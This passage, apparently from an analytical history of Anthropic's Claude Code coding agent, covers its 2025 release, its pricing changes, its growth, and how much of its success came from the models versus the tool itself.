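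The team did not insist on pull requests, and reviews were light. Besides the automatic updates, Cherny had added usage tracking early on, so the team could see what people did with the program. The engineers also used Claude Code to find and fix its own bugs, so each improvement could speed up the next, although nobody has published a measure of how much time this saved. The light reviews may also help explain how many bugs the first outside users found.

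Alex Isken, who worked in product marketing, came up with the name "Claude Code" for the release, and the team liked it because it needed no explanation. It described the tool's job instead of its interface, as the old name, Claude CLI, had done, so it still fit once the tool spread beyond the terminal.

### The research preview

Anthropic released the tool on 24 February 2025, the same day as the model it ran on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the announcement, the company told developers they could "delegate substantial engineering tasks to Claude directly from their terminal". The American Bazaar quoted a longer list of abilities, including searching and editing code, writing and running tests, and sending finished work to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

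Anthropic also called the release a "limited research preview" and named some of its weaknesses. ActuIA's *Anthropic introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first hybrid reasoning model* reports that the company promised more reliable tool calls, support for long-running commands and a better display. The first two matter a great deal to an agent. When a tool call fails, the model has to use another pass of the loop to correct it, and the agent can't run a large project's tests if it can't wait for a long command to finish.

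Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer at once or write out its reasoning first. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model and Claude Code* calls this an "Extended Thinking" mode. Anthropic charged $3 for every million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $15 for every million it wrote, including its reasoning. At those prices, the $6 that an active user spent on an average day would buy two million tokens of reading or 400,000 of writing. Claude Code sends the conversation back to the model on every pass, so a long session uses tokens quickly.

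The reception was mixed. Cat Wu remembers complaints about bugs, and Cherny has since said that the tool was not an immediate hit. He admits in *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic* that early versions made errors and got stuck in loops that cost users money.

Some people loved the tool straight away. Austin Ray of Ramp, who already did as much of his work as he could in a terminal, says he decided within five minutes that it would change everything. He reasoned that a program that can read files, edit them and run bash has what it needs to build anything else. He messaged colleagues about it, then began going to their desks to get them to install it and try it on whatever they were doing. Soon he was meeting Cherny and Wu every week to give feedback.

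Jarred Sumner's experience was less smooth. He asked Claude Code to add a form of data compression to Bun and gave it the relevant technical standards. Its first attempt was poor, but the feature worked after several rounds of correction. Sumner then changed Bun's priorities so that Claude Code could work on the project more easily. When others at Bun discussed banning the tool, he was the first to object.

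Tristan Hume, the Anthropic engineer who found the tool too weak for most of his work, thought it was bad at writing tools for itself and at learning as it investigated. The difference between these three users probably has a lot to do with their work. Sumner could supply a published standard and check the result against it, while Hume's systems had no public documentation for Claude to learn from.

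Anthropic picked Ray and Sumner for its history, so their examples show only that some outsiders were enthusiastic. Both also have closer ties to the company than an ordinary customer does. Anthropic later bought Bun, and Ray has appeared in Anthropic's video series *Office Hours with Boris Cherny*.

### General availability and the move to subscriptions

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic made Claude Code generally available and released new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Programmers could now use the tool in their code editors and have it handle tasks on GitHub, so people who disliked working in a terminal had less reason to avoid it.

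How people paid for Claude Code had begun to change three weeks earlier. According to Oikon's *Why Claude Code Suddenly Went Viral in June 2025*, Anthropic launched its Max subscription on 10 April without Claude Code and added the tool on 1 May. Max cost $100 or $200 a month. By August, Anthropic's *Your code's new collaborator* also listed Claude Code under the Pro plan, at $20 a month or $17 with annual billing.

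Claude Code grew very fast after May. Gergely Orosz reported in September that usage had risen more than tenfold in three months, doubling about every 27 days. The annual revenue rate of more than $500 million equals about $42 million a month.

The tenfold figure is ambiguous because "usage" could mean people, sessions or tokens. People who pay for every token have much more reason than subscribers to hesitate before starting another task. If Anthropic was counting tokens, part of the growth may have come from existing users who stopped limiting their use. The revenue figure is harder to dismiss because customers had to pay.

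### What the models contributed

Cherny attributes much of the tool's success to the models. He told Y Combinator that Anthropic builds for the model it expects to have in six months. This means accepting a product that often fails, expecting that a later model will make it work. Wu described the same habit to Latent Space in spring 2025, but she gave the horizon as three months and called that number arbitrary.

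In the same interview, Cherny said that if the team had wanted broad appeal at once, it would have built another AI editor like Cursor or Windsurf. Claude Code was a bet on something that might be a big product in a year or so, as the models improved. This prediction is better evidence than his later remarks because he made it before that summer's growth. It also came true sooner than he suggested.

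Ben Mann describes the same bet with numbers. A team builds something that works two or three times in ten, the next model raises that to eight, and the one after that to nine or more. 字母榜 mentions no test behind these figures, so they are best read as a rule of thumb. They show how a better model could suddenly make an unchanged program worth using.

Suppose a job takes a programmer 30 minutes by hand, and each attempt by Claude takes 10 minutes of the programmer's time, mostly to check the result. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the programmer needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which take 10/*p* minutes.

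- At *p* = 0.25, that is 40 minutes, so it is quicker to do the job by hand.
- At *p* = 0.8, it is 12.5 minutes.
- At *p* = 0.9, it is about 11 minutes.

The break-even point is one success in three. Once a model passes it, the tool goes from wasting time to saving a lot of it, while the later step from 80% to 90% saves barely a minute. Real tasks are messier, since a failed attempt may still contain something useful and the programmer may miss a mistake. But the example explains why Ray and Hume could both be right about the same program. Its chance of success was probably above the break-even point for Ray's work and below it for most of Hume's.

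The share of code that Claude wrote also rose as the models improved. According to Ernest Chiang's notes on the Lenny's Podcast interview, Cherny said Claude wrote 20% of his code in February 2025, 30% in May and 100% by November. WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026) gives the starting figure as 10%. In December 2025 Willison quoted Cherny as saying that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line of his 259 pull requests from the previous thirty days. A year earlier, Cherny said, Claude had struggled to write bash commands without escaping errors, which make the terminal misread characters such as quotation marks, and had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time.

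The trend is believable, but the early figures don't fit together well. In spring 2025 Cherny told Latent Space that Claude had written perhaps 80 or 90% of Claude Code's code, with a lot of human review. If Claude was writing only 30% of his code in May, his colleagues must have relied on it far more than he did. If he contributed a quarter of the code, for example, Claude would have needed to write about 97% of everyone else's to reach 80% overall. That is possible in a small team of enthusiasts, but it seems more likely that the estimates were loose or measured different things.

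By late 2025 Wolff put the share of the team's production code at 90%, which fits a steady rise better. But the program had changed along with the models, so these percentages measure how well the two worked together.

### What the program contributed

The strongest evidence that the tool itself mattered is that people liked it before the models were very good. Anthropic's engineers adopted it when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it won Ray over when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three months before Claude 4. In both cases, a terminal, a loop and a few tools made an existing model more useful.

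Rivals could also buy the same models. Cursor ran on Anthropic's models when Claude Code came out, and both it and Windsurf were introducing their own agents in early 2025. Better models can explain why programmers began to hand whole tasks to agents, but not, by themselves, why so many chose Claude Code over a competitor that used the same model.

This argument is limited because the same model may work better in some programs than in others. If Anthropic used what it learned from Claude Code to improve its models, as Labs had intended, later models may have suited Claude Code better than they suited Cursor. The companies behind the two products also had different incentives. A company that charges $20 a month for a tool and pays for the model's tokens has reason to limit how much text each request uses. Claude Code's early users paid for their own tokens, and Wu said the team aimed to give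 them the smartest results the model could produce.

The simple design probably helped too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so a long session eventually has to drop something. Cherny told Latent Space that the team had tried rewriting the results of old tool calls and cutting old messages. In the end it just asked Claude to summarise the conversation and carried on from the summary. For memory, the team similarly considered elaborate systems but settled on a text file of notes that the program reads at the start. A better model writes better summaries and makes better use of the notes, and the engineers have little to rebuild when it arrives.

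That makes it hard to divide the credit between the tool and the models. The program was good partly because its makers left so much to the model. They also kept replacing its code, and Cherny told Y Combinator that no part of Claude Code had survived from six months earlier. Any lasting advantage therefore lay in the team's approach.

### Price, and the problem of timing

At $6 a day, someone who used Claude Code on twenty working days a month would pay about $120, slightly more than the price of the cheaper Max plan. The subscription saved this average user little. It mattered much more to heavy users, whose bills could be many times higher, and to people curious about the tool, who could later try it on a $20 plan without tracking usage charges.

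The developer Chris Raroque was one of the heavy users. In Modern Creator Network's *I was wrong about Claude Code* (2025), he says he left Cursor after a week with Claude Code, though he had recently published a video about working in Cursor. The write-up credits the Max plan with changing everything for him and mentions an API bill of $3,400. But he posted his account on 20 June, a month after Claude 4 came out, so even his case doesn't separate the effect of price from that of the new models.

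Cherny played down cost when Latent Space asked about it. Engineers are expensive, he said, so a tool that makes one 50 or 70% more productive is worth far more than it costs. This is reasonable for an employer but less so for a hobbyist or freelancer who pays for it personally. During a dispute in April 2026 over whether the $20 plan would keep Claude Code, Willison doubted that even its excellent reputation could persuade newcomers to start at $100.

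It is hard to tell whether the tool or the models made Claude Code succeed, because the models, the program and the price all changed within a few months in 2025, and a competitor changed its prices too.

| Date | Models | Program | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Research preview | Users pay per token |
| Spring | – | Web access, automatic summaries, auto-accept | – |
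| 1 May | – | – | Max plan includes Claude Code |
| 22 May | Claude 4 | General availability, with editor and GitHub integration | – |
| 16 June | – | – | Cursor replaces request limits with compute limits on its $20 plan |
| By August | – | – | $20 Pro plan includes Claude Code |

Willison noted at the time that the change at Cursor confused many of its customers, and it may have sent some of them to Claude Code. Oikon dates the surge in public attention to June, after the first subscription change and the new models. A total for the whole summer cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

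Anthropic could probably find out more from its own records. Between 1 May and 21 May the price had changed but the models had not, so a jump in use during those three weeks would point to the subscription. Customers who kept paying per token after 22 May got new models without a new way of paying, so growth in their use would point to the models. They also got the editor integration that day, however, so Anthropic would need to look separately at those who stayed in the terminal. The company has not published such figures.

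Later growth is some further evidence that the models made Claude Code succeed. According to 虎嗅网, Cherny said in May 2026 that demand had risen 80-fold in a year and that growth had turned upward repeatedly as new Opus models came out. One such upturn could easily be a coincidence, but several are harder to attribute to a subscription that Anthropic introduced in 2025. However, new models also bring publicity and new features, and outsiders have not seen the growth curve Cherny described.
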